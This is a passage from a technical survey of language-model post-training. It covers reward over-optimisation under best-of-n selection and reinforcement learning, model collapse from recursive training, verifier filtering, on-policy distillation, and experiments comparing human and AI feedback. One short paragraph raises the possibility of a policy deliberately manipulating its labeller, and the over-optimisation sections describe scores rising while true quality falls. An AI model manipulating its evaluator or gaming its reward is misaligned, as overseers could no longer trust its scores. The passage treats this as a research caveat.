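which is 1.77 for $n = 16$ and 2.82 for $n = 256$. The scores here have variance 2, so these figures need multiplying by $\sqrt{2}$. The winning completion scores about 2.50 on average for best-of-16 and about 4.0 for best-of-256. Since the average completion scores 0, these are the apparent gains.

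The true gains are smaller. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that when quality and error are independent and normal,

$$E[X \mid S = s] = E[X] + (s - E[X] - E[Z])\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the true gains are about 1.25 and 2.0. The other half of each apparent gain is error that happens to favour the selected sample. A noisier labeller raises the apparent gain and lowers the true one. If the error had variance 3, best-of-16 would have an apparent gain of about 3.5 and a true gain of only 0.88.

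Selection also moves the output away from the original policy. The KL divergence between the two is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ and 4.55 for $n = 256$. Many papers had given this formula as the exact value, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when $n$ samples are unlikely to include duplicates, as with long completions, but it can otherwise be far too high. If a policy has only two equally likely answers, best-of-$n$ can move it by at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as $n$ increases.

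Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $n$ completions, judged by the score used for selection, beats a fresh completion from the original policy at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, which is 94 per cent for $n = 16$. Judged by true quality, it wins about 83 per cent of the time in the normal example.

A more general limit takes the labeller's training data into account. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model post-training as a choice among many responses of independent, normally distributed quality. They prove that the true gain cannot exceed

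$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pC)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality, $K$ is the KL divergence from the original policy, $C$ is the number of preference comparisons behind the labeller, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At 1.84 nats the limit from $K$ is 1.92, so the noisy labeller's 1.25 falls well short of it. The limit from $C$ rises very slowly. If every response is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Any further drift risks over-optimisation, meaning that the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

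### Errors with heavy tails

In the normal example, true quality keeps rising however large $n$ becomes, because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A score of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from a quality of 3 and an error of 3 than from a quality of 0 and an error of 6.

This can reverse when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the quality's, a very high score most likely reflects ordinary quality and an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for such errors when they are independent of quality, under mild further conditions. As the developer raises the minimum score, the average true quality of the completions that pass tends back to the original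 policy's average. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Penalising KL divergence does not prevent this. Suppose that the original policy's chance of scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so that one completion in a billion scores above 1,000. A policy that raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average score, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.15 nats. A policy that instead scores above a million once in 100,000 completions also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. With the normal scores of the earlier example, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 25 nats. Nearly all of the heavy-tailed policy's completions are the same as before, so its true quality hardly changes.

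Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of them. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 completions by a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. If the chat model produced the best sequence they found in 1 per cent of its completions, the KL divergence would be 13.35 nats and the average score would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and the result need not hold for other labellers.

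The results of Kwa and colleagues imply that optimisation should not reduce true quality if errors have light tails and are independent of quality. But Gao and colleagues measured such a reduction in experiments with reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality.

### Errors that favour an easy feature

Dependence can do damage even when errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the labeller is exact for very good and very bad completions. For those within one standard deviation of the average, its error has a standard deviation of 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from this middle group, because a large error there is much likelier than equally extreme quality. (The paper gives the limiting quality as 0. Working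 through the example gives 1, the top of the middle group, but in either case selection stops improving quality.)

The tail of the error still matters when the error is not independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives an example of the strong form in which quality is never negative and the error has a heavy tail whose shape depends on quality. As the score rises, expected quality falls to zero, its lowest possible value.

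For language models, the most familiar dependence involves a feature that is easy to produce, such as length. Suppose quality rises by one point per 100 words up to 400 words and then falls at the same rate, but the reward model was trained only on answers shorter than 400 words. It will learn to score longer answers higher. Best-of-$n$ selection can do little harm if the policy seldom produces more than 400 words, since it can choose only among the policy's own answers. Reinforcement learning, however, can keep making the answers longer. A 600-word answer has the same quality as a 200-word answer but three times the score.

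Gao and colleagues use a similar example and attribute most of the fall in quality in their experiments to this kind of failure, where the policy moves outside the range in which the reward model was trained. The normal model cannot produce a rise followed by a fall, because if quality and score are jointly normal, expected quality is a straight-line function of the score.

### Retraining on a model's own output

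A developer can also train a model on its own output repeatedly, sampling new data from each trained model. The simplest version fits a normal distribution to $M$ samples, draws $M$ new samples from the fitted distribution and repeats, discarding the old data each time. The maximum-likelihood estimate of variance, which is the average squared distance from the sample mean, is on average $1 - 1/M$ times the true variance, because the sample mean lies closer to its own sample than the true mean does. With $M = 100$, the expected variance after 100 generations is $0.99^{100}$ times the original, or about 37 per cent of it.

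The median run keeps only about 13 per cent of the original variance, which is below the average because a minority of high-variance runs raise the average. Dividing by $M - 1$ to correct the estimate keeps the expected variance constant, but the median still falls to about 36 per cent, because a long product of random factors tends to shrink even when each factor averages 1.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that under recursive maximum-likelihood training, the variance tends to zero and the mean settles at a constant, usually not the original mean. Adding up the expected movements of the mean gives a root-mean-square error of exactly one original standard deviation. A larger sample size $M$ slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it or reduce this error.

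Rare words disappear in a similar way. A word with probability 1 in 1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words. If it is absent, a model fitted to the word counts gives it probability zero, and no later generation can bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues reported this kind of loss in 2024. According to the summary in *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), they found that the tails of the original distribution disappear when models train recursively on model output. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes the loss of variance as provably inevitable, regardless of model capacity, if each generation's synthetic data entirely replace the earlier data.

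The usual reply is that developers need not discard the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this case in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), which studies what happens when real and synthetic data accumulate. A calculation with the mean of a normal distribution shows why accumulation helps. Fix the variance at 1 and let the developer estimate the mean from $n$ real samples, which gives an expected squared error of $1/n$. If $n$ new synthetic samples replace the data in each generation, every generation adds another $1/n$, so the error grows without limit. If the developer keeps all the data, the batch added in generation $t$ makes up only $1/t$ of the total and adds $1/(t^2 n)$. The error then never exceeds

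$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6n} \approx \frac{1.64}{n},$$

even though real data become a negligible share of the total. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reaches a similar limit without keeping the old data. Doubling the number of synthetic samples in each generation holds the error to $2/n$.

Whether this refutes the collapse result depends on the definition of collapse, and researchers have not agreed on one, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They say a model has collapsed if it ends up worse than one trained on the original real data alone. An error of $1.64/n$ meets that definition, but not one that requires error to grow without limit. In this example, unfiltered synthetic data can only add error, because the samples contain no information about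 the true mean that the model did not already have.

### Filtering the output with a biased verifier

Filtering synthetic data can add information. Yi and colleagues study this in linear regression, where an outcome $y$ is a weighted sum of inputs $x$ plus noise and the aim is to find the true weights $\theta^*$. The developer estimates the weights from a small real dataset, generates synthetic points from the estimate, keeps those that a verifier accepts, and re-estimates the weights from those points alone. The verifier can be a person or a stronger model, not just a unit test or proof checker.

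The verifier has approximate knowledge of the answer, which the model represents as a ball with centre $\theta_c$ and radius $r$ that contains $\theta^*$. It accepts a point if

$$|y - x^\top \theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c,$$

where $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$ is the verifier's bias.

In a single round, rejecting points far from the verifier's prediction removes some of the random error in the first estimate. It also pulls the estimate towards $\theta_c$, which adds error if the verifier is biased. Filtering helps at first if the real dataset was small enough to leave a lot of random error, the verifier's bias is small, and enough synthetic points pass the filter. One round cannot remove all the error, even with an unbiased verifier and unlimited synthetic data.

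The influence of the real data fades over many rounds. Each round brings the estimate closer to $\theta_c$, and the estimate converges to $\theta_c$ if the number of accepted points keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but does not change the limit.

A one-dimensional example shows how early gains can reverse. Suppose the true value is 0, the first estimate is −1, the verifier's centre is 0.3, and each round halves the estimate's distance from the centre. The estimate moves to −0.35, −0.025, 0.14 and 0.22, and eventually approaches 0.3. Its error falls from 1 to 0.025 in two rounds, then climbs towards 0.3. The developer should have stopped after the second round, but would need a measure of error independent of the verifier to know that. If the centre had been at 2, the final estimate would have been worse than the first, with an error near 2 instead of 1.

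Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in a small image generator that learned to draw handwritten digits from 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a second network scored the generator's output and kept the top 10 per cent. With a scorer trained on 60,000 real images, the generator reached 21.17 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on those 60,000 images. With weaker scorers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. So the best result with a scorer still depended on 60,000 real images, which influenced the generator through the scorer instead of serving as its training data.

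Filtering by preference has a different long-run effect. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analysed loops in which people's preferred choices determine what the next model trains on. Yi and colleagues report that the model in this analysis converges to the completions with the highest reward, so expected reward reaches its maximum but diversity collapses. The collapse happens even with unlimited samples, so it is separate from the sampling loss described earlier.

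Repeated best-of-2 selection can quickly concentrate a policy's output on the answers that the labeller scores highest. Suppose that the top-scoring kind of answer makes up 1 per cent of the output, and that in each round the developer keeps the higher-scoring of two samples and trains the policy to match the distribution of the selected samples exactly. The share rises to about 2 per cent after one round and 4 per cent after two. After ten rounds it is above 99.99 per cent, because ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024. Repeated mild selection can therefore amplify a labeller's errors as much as a single round of very aggressive selection.

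### On-policy distillation as a reward for each token

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, show that on-policy distillation is a form of reinforcement learning. With $p$ for the student's distribution at some position and $q$ for the teacher's, the reverse KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log q(v) + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v).$$

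The first part is the student's average reward if the reward for each token $v$ is $\log q(v)$. The second is the entropy of the student's distribution, which is higher when the student spreads its probability over more tokens.

Take the earlier three-token example, with student probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and teacher probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The average reward is −1.61 and the entropy is 1.03, which sum to −0.585. A student that always produced the teacher's most likely token would get a higher reward, $\ln 0.6$ or −0.51, but have zero entropy, so its total would also be −0.51. The maximum is 0, and the student reaches it only by matching the teacher's probabilities exactly. As Li and colleagues note, the KL divergence over whole completions equals the expected sum of these token-level divergences along text the student generates, so matching the teacher is also optimal for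 whole completions.

The objective therefore does not reward a student for surpassing its teacher, and a student that has already done so can get worse. Li and colleagues tested this with a model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning. When they distilled from the model's own earlier checkpoint, its score fell almost exactly to where it had been before reinforcement learning. Distilling from a larger model in the same family lowered the score to about the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student. The objective rewards agreement with the teacher's token probabilities, and a teacher's benchmark score can be a poor guide to those.

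The ceiling applies to the distribution, so a student can still beat its teacher on a benchmark before training converges, or when several teachers contribute different skills. A developer can also change the objective so that the optimum lies beyond the teacher. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) credits earlier work by Yang and colleagues with treating distillation as reinforcement learning under a KL constraint and extrapolating the reward. The token reward can be $\log(q/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the student's starting distribution, with a penalty for moving away from $p_0$. When the reward and penalty have equal weight, the optimum is still the teacher's distribution. Doubling the reward in the three-token example would raise the third token's probability to 0.85, above the teacher's 0.6. Extrapolation helps only if the change from $p_0$ to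 the teacher's distribution is in the direction of better answers.

The student may also fail to approach the teacher at all. Cui and colleagues point out that the usual update treats the student's text so far as fixed and gives each token only its immediate signal, so a token gets no penalty for leading to a bad continuation. Hong and colleagues stress that each update also changes the text on which the next one trains. In one failed run that Cui and colleagues examined, the loss converged smoothly while 99.4 per cent of the student's answers ran to the length limit and 38 per cent were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own answers, 2.1 per cent hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. The teacher nevertheless gave relatively high scores to long, repetitive student text, perhaps because repeated text is easy to predict.

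### What linear and Gaussian models leave out

In the selection model, each completion's error is independent, but a real reward model makes much the same error on every completion that shares some feature. When selection is repeated, this bias can affect every round.

These mathematical models also reduce quality to one number or one correct set of weights. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that language may have no single true model and that there can be a trade-off between accuracy and diversity. A filter could make a language model more accurate on average while removing most of the variety in its output.

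The theory of verified retraining also assumes that the verifier stays the same. DeepSeek's policy scores its own answers, so its scoring standard can shift with each update. The proof of convergence to a fixed centre does not cover that case.

None of the mathematical models includes a policy that deliberately manipulates its labeller. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture such manipulation, because the language models they used in 2022 were too weak to do it. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once language models became capable enough to do it.

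## Experiments on training with model scores and preferences

A preference label from a model judge costs much less than one from a person, but the saving is worthwhile only if the resulting policy is about as good. Researchers can check this by training one policy on each kind of label and asking people which policy's answers they prefer. According to Lambert, AI feedback began with pairwise preferences and more recently expanded to rubric-based rewards.

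### Human labels against model labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) ran such a comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They started with pairs of texts that people had already compared, which were summaries of Reddit posts from OpenAI and two sets of chatbot answers from Anthropic, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. PaLM 2 Large then labelled the pairs again. The team took the probabilities the model gave to answering "1" and "2", repeated the process with the candidates in the opposite order, and averaged each candidate's probabilities across the two orders. A label could therefore be 0.6 to 0.4, which records uncertainty that an ordinary preference pair does not.

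For each task, the team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the model's labels. They then used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning, starting from the same fine-tuned version of the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. People judged the results.

On summaries, people preferred the policy trained with model labels to the starting model 71 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the policy trained with human labels. The figures for helpfulness were 63 and 64 per cent. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained with model labels 50 per cent of the time on summaries and 52 per cent on helpfulness, neither of which differs significantly from a tie. People rated 88 per cent of that policy's answers harmless, compared with 76 per cent for the policy trained with human labels and 64 per cent for the starting model.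 The harmlessness ratings don't show whether the harmless answers were also useful.

Some of the improvement over the starting model came from writing longer summaries. Both trained policies wrote summaries of just over 160 characters on average, against 132 for the starting model. When Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates at equal length, they fell from 71 and 73 per cent to 59 and 61 per cent. This correction removed more than half of the margin above 50 per cent, but the two kinds of label still performed about equally. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction.

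Lee and colleagues estimate that a summary label costs \$0.06 from a model and \$0.67 from a person. The model estimate uses GPT-4's prices at the time, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and the human estimate uses Google Cloud's annotation rate. Neither includes the cost of training annotators or setting up the model.

PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human preference on only 78 per cent of summary pairs. The paper estimates that people agree with each other 73 to 77 per cent of the time, but this comparison probably favours the model, because the team had kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. The reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences for summaries correctly 79.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.2 per cent for the one trained on model labels. For helpfulness, the figures were 76.0 and 67.8 per cent. Despite these gaps, the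 resulting policies performed about equally well.

Even a poor labeller was useful. PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is the same size as the policy, agreed with people on only 62.7 per cent of summary pairs. In 56 per cent of pairs, it chose the same position after the team swapped the summaries, so it was often responding to their order and not their text. Yet people preferred the policy trained with its labels to the starting model 68 per cent of the time, not significantly less than the 71 per cent with the large labeller. Averaging over both orders offsets much of the position bias, and much of the remaining noise cancels out over tens of thousands of pairs.

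The team also tried reinforcement learning without a reward model. PaLM 2 Extra-Small scored each new answer from 1 to 10, and people preferred the resulting policy to the one trained on preferences from a labeller of the same size 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after the length correction. For helpfulness, the scorer and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy 66 per cent of the time. This setup resembles DeepSeek's use of the policy as its own judge, except that Google's scorer did not change during training.

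*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) still cites this work as evidence that model labels can match human ones on summarization and dialogue. The experiment shows that they can, but the models were small or are now old and the tasks were short, so it is weak evidence of how today's judges would compare with expert annotators on long or technical answers.

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from mixing human and model labels. A reward model trained on both produced a policy that beat the starting model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. They suggested collecting far more model labels than human ones, or using model labels first and human labels afterwards. Miranda and colleagues proposed sending only some comparisons to people and the rest to a model. In *Your Weak LLM is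 Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a weak model learns from a labelled set and then labels a larger unlabelled one. The 2026 statistical overview describes new theoretical work on recovering human preferences from many biased model labels and a few good human ones.

### When the critic is stronger than the teacher

Google's experiment compared two sources of preferences, but it did not test whether preferences were the best thing to get from a strong model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that many open pipelines used GPT-3.5 to write completions for SFT and the stronger GPT-4 to supply preferences. An improvement after the second step might therefore come from learning on preferences or from using a better model.

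To separate these explanations, they took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and trained several open base models. In the standard pipeline, they fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's completions for 10 per cent of the prompts. For the other 90 per cent, GPT-4 chose between a completion from GPT-3.5 and one from the fine-tuned model, and they then trained that model on these preferences with DPO. The alternative was SFT alone, using GPT-4's completions for all the prompts.

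Training on GPT-4's preferences after SFT on GPT-3.5's completions often improved the win rate by more than 10 points over SFT alone, with Llama 7B the main exception. But SFT on GPT-4's completions matched or beat this two-step pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote the initial completions too, the preference step added little or nothing. The results with Claude in place of GPT-4 were similar. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the pipeline's improvement was "virtually entirely" due to the gap between the model that wrote the completions and the model that supplied the preferences.

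These results all come from AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The critic and the judge were the same model with the same prompt. This should have favoured the policies trained on the critic's preferences, so their failure to win is more striking. However, a GPT-4 judge may also be biased towards text that resembles GPT-4's, which would favour SFT on GPT-4's completions. No people compared the answers, so the experiment does not show which policy people would prefer.

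A small simulation suggests why imitating a teacher can work better than training on preferences. It has 100 possible answers, a teacher whose answers rank around the 80th percentile and a student whose answers rank around the 40th. A critic that knows the true ranking compares pairs of the student's answers. Training on those comparisons improves the student, but imitating the teacher improves it more, because the student rarely writes an answer as good as the teacher's for the critic to pick. If the student sometimes wrote better answers than the teacher, training on preferences could improve it more than imitation.

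The base model mattered too. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1 per cent with pairs that included its own completions and 68.5 per cent when Llama 7B's completions replaced them. Llama 7B, the weaker model, barely benefited from Mistral's completions, reaching 47.6 per cent with them and 45.0 per cent with its own.

Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their result to human feedback. Human preferences can contain information that human-written completions lack, because people judge detailed answers more easily than they write them. A strong language model, however, can easily write good answers, and comparing two long answers can take more compute than writing one because the model has to read both. To show that a judge's feedback caused an improvement, a developer therefore needs a control run with SFT on the judge's own completions.

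### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Preference training can work without a stronger model, although the critique might suggest otherwise. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) improved a model using pairs in which both completions came from models no better than it was. This worked because the difference between the two completions carried a useful signal.

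They began with UltraFeedback and removed completions written by models roughly as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or better. Llama 3.1 8B initially averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. SFT on the preferred completions lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the same completions, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 64.5.

A deliberately artificial experiment isolates the effect. The team counted the bold section headings in each answer and treated more headings as better. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average before this training. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO with three headings preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the count to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1. The preferred answers never contained more than three headings,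 so the model had learned from the pairs to favor more headings and had gone far beyond the examples. It had not learned when to stop, which would be a serious problem if the preference came from a judge's mistake.

The effect was much smaller for general quality. Training Llama 3.1 8B with its own answers marked as better than those of a 3B Llama model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the preferences reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and SFT on the 8B model's own answers alone lowered it to 62.7.

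The largest test used Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The original preference data contains answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and scoring those answers with GPT-4o cost about \$10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the 271,000 prompts and the 8-billion-parameter student, but took the chosen answers from a small model and the rejected answers from an even smaller one in the same family. They did not use a judge to evaluate the pairs. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

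| Preference data for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Student's average afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Several stronger models | 63.0 |

The averages understate how strong the small teachers were on some tasks. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the student rose from 31.2 to 42.6. Part of that improvement could come from learning from a model that was better at math. Llama 3.2 3B gives clearer evidence that a student can improve without a stronger teacher. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 75.7, just below the student's 76.0, but training on its pairs raised the student's score to 81.5.

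About a third of the total gain from the best pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges the answers and the student's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Without it, the average gain over the other ten benchmarks is still about 4.4 points, but the small lead over the original Tülu 3 data almost disappears. The cheap pairs matched the expensive ones.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. A classifier here is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. At first this improves the student if

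$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e,$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error.

If the student has a cosine of 0.6 and the teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, their accuracies are about 70, 60 and 53 per cent, and the left side is 0.128. When the three errors point in unrelated directions in 10,000 dimensions, the right side is typically about 0.007 in size, so two much weaker teachers can improve the student. In 10 dimensions, it is typically about 0.22, and training often fails. Training also fails in 10,000 dimensions if the better teacher makes the same errors as the student, because the right side is then about 0.46. The proof that most pairs of teachers work requires their errors to be largely unrelated to the student's, which may not be true of language models with similar training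 data.

The team then made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student's improvement increased with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The two datasets that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion or 14-billion one made the student worse. The rejected answers in these datasets were probably far better than the student's own. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers, so the team suspects that the student was unlearning good behaviour.

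The preference pairs for SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3 use a large Qwen 3 model for the chosen answer and a small one for the rejected answer. The gap between the models is so wide that the rejected answer is unlikely to be good, but the plateau suggests that much of that gap may be unnecessary.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether a judge would choose better than a rule of always preferring the larger model's response. GPT-4o relabelled the best small-model pairs and agreed with the rule 80.5 per cent of the time. The student averaged 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the rule, so using a judge brought no overall benefit for these pairs.

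Differences in the students' earlier training may explain why these results appear to conflict with the critique by Sharma and colleagues. DPO on the 3B model's answers helped the Tülu student more than SFT on the 72B model's answers, but that student had already been through SFT on strong data, including GPT-4o completions. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that this may have reduced the benefit of further SFT. The base models in the critique had no such prior training. Imitating a strong teacher may provide most of the early improvement, and contrasts between answers may become more useful once further imitation adds little.

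### Good scores for selection, poor guidance for reinforcement learning

Many pipelines need a scorer, and developers commonly choose one by its accuracy on a benchmark. Malik and colleagues tested how well this works with RewardBench 2. They had an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model write 16 completions for each prompt from seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the completion it scored highest. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the completions they selected. Scores on the factuality questions were the best predictor, and those on the mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding particularly well.

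This is good evidence for choosing a scorer for best-of-n selection at inference time. Rejection sampling also trains the policy on the selected answers, which can make it worse. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers without selection, it lost 1.2 points. They used the model's single answer from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so this is not quite the random control that Lambert recommends. Still, the result shows why a developer cannot assume that the benefit of selecting good answers will remain after fine-tuning on them.

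RewardBench 2 scores predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 model with each of 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before this training, and a DPO version with comparable preference data scored 60.3. Very low RewardBench 2 scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of roughly the same quality, close to the DPO version.

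Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. The team traced this to mismatches. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, such as a Llama Instruct model scoring a Tülu policy, even though both descend from the same Llama base. They also fell when the reward model had trained on a different collection of prompts. Weakening the penalty for drift did not close the gap. The paper recommends applying a good reward model's recipe to one's own policy instead of downloading the top-scoring one.

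A scorer for best-of-n has only to rank a fixed set of completions. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the differences matter too. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to everything the policy is likely to write, however accurate its ranking. They call the spread of these scores the reward variance. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

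$$\left(\text{average reward variance}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

The earlier completions scored 0.2, 1.1, 0.7 and −0.3. Another reward model might give them 0.51, 0.54, 0.53 and 0.50. The ranking is the same, so best-of-four selection keeps the same completion. But the variance falls from about 0.28 to 0.00025, which makes the lower bound on training time about ten times as long. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would solve the problem here. It helps less when the reward model already uses its full range, but mostly to separate kinds of completions that this policy never produces.

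Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, treating the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM as the ground truth. They made a second reward model that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but separated their scores less. Its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.630 for a reward model that ranked only 66 per cent of the policy's completions correctly. Training on the less accurate model raised the ArmoRM score considerably faster. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model could even work better than training on ArmoRM itself.

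Across the few scorers in this experiment, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own completions had a correlation of −0.28, largely because the team had deliberately included a perfect ranker with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar mismatch with human judges. Of two reward models for summaries, the one with 77.9 per cent accuracy produced a worse policy than the one with 74.2 per cent.

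The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues showed this in a second experiment, which used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies. The reward model with the highest variance always raised its own score the most, but the true score did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. Accuracy matters more as training continues and the risk of over-optimisation grows.

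## Experiments on distillation from stronger models

Sharma and colleagues relied on a model judge, so they could not tell whether their student models had picked up GPT-4's ability or only its style. Tests with known answers can distinguish the two, and student models' scores on them improved greatly between 2023 and 2025.

### From chat answers to reasoning traces

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues, was the most influential early study. The team fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the fine-tuned models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on automatic benchmarks for tasks that the imitation data barely covered, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT. They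 had learned to imitate ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, and the raters often missed their factual errors.

Larger base models helped much more than more imitation data, so the team advised open developers to focus on improving base models. But the team also found that imitation could work for a narrow task if the training data covered that task well. Song and Zheng cite the study as evidence that a model can closely imitate its teacher's style without matching its competence.

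Student models can also learn to imitate the long traces that reasoning models write before answering, in which they try approaches, check results and correct mistakes. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 completions made with its reasoning model R1. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) note in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* that about 600,000 of these were reasoning samples kept after rejection sampling.

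DeepSeek's report on R1, from January 2025, also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen 2.5 32B. DeepSeek trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems, and fine-tuned another on R1's data. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 mathematics problems, the distilled model scored 72.6 per cent and the reinforcement learning model scored 47.0. On LiveCodeBench, they scored 57.2 and 40.2 respectively.

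These benchmarks check final answers, so style alone can't explain the gap. The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, which learned through large-scale reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show why distillation worked so much better than in 2023, because both the base models and the training data had changed.

Reinforcement learning can still improve a model substantially after distillation. In tests by Cui and colleagues, JustRL-1.5B, a small R1 student that other researchers trained further with reinforcement learning, averaged 39.3 per cent on the AIME exams of 2024 to 2026. The same student averaged 20.9 per cent without the extra training.

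### Which teacher, how many answers, which filter

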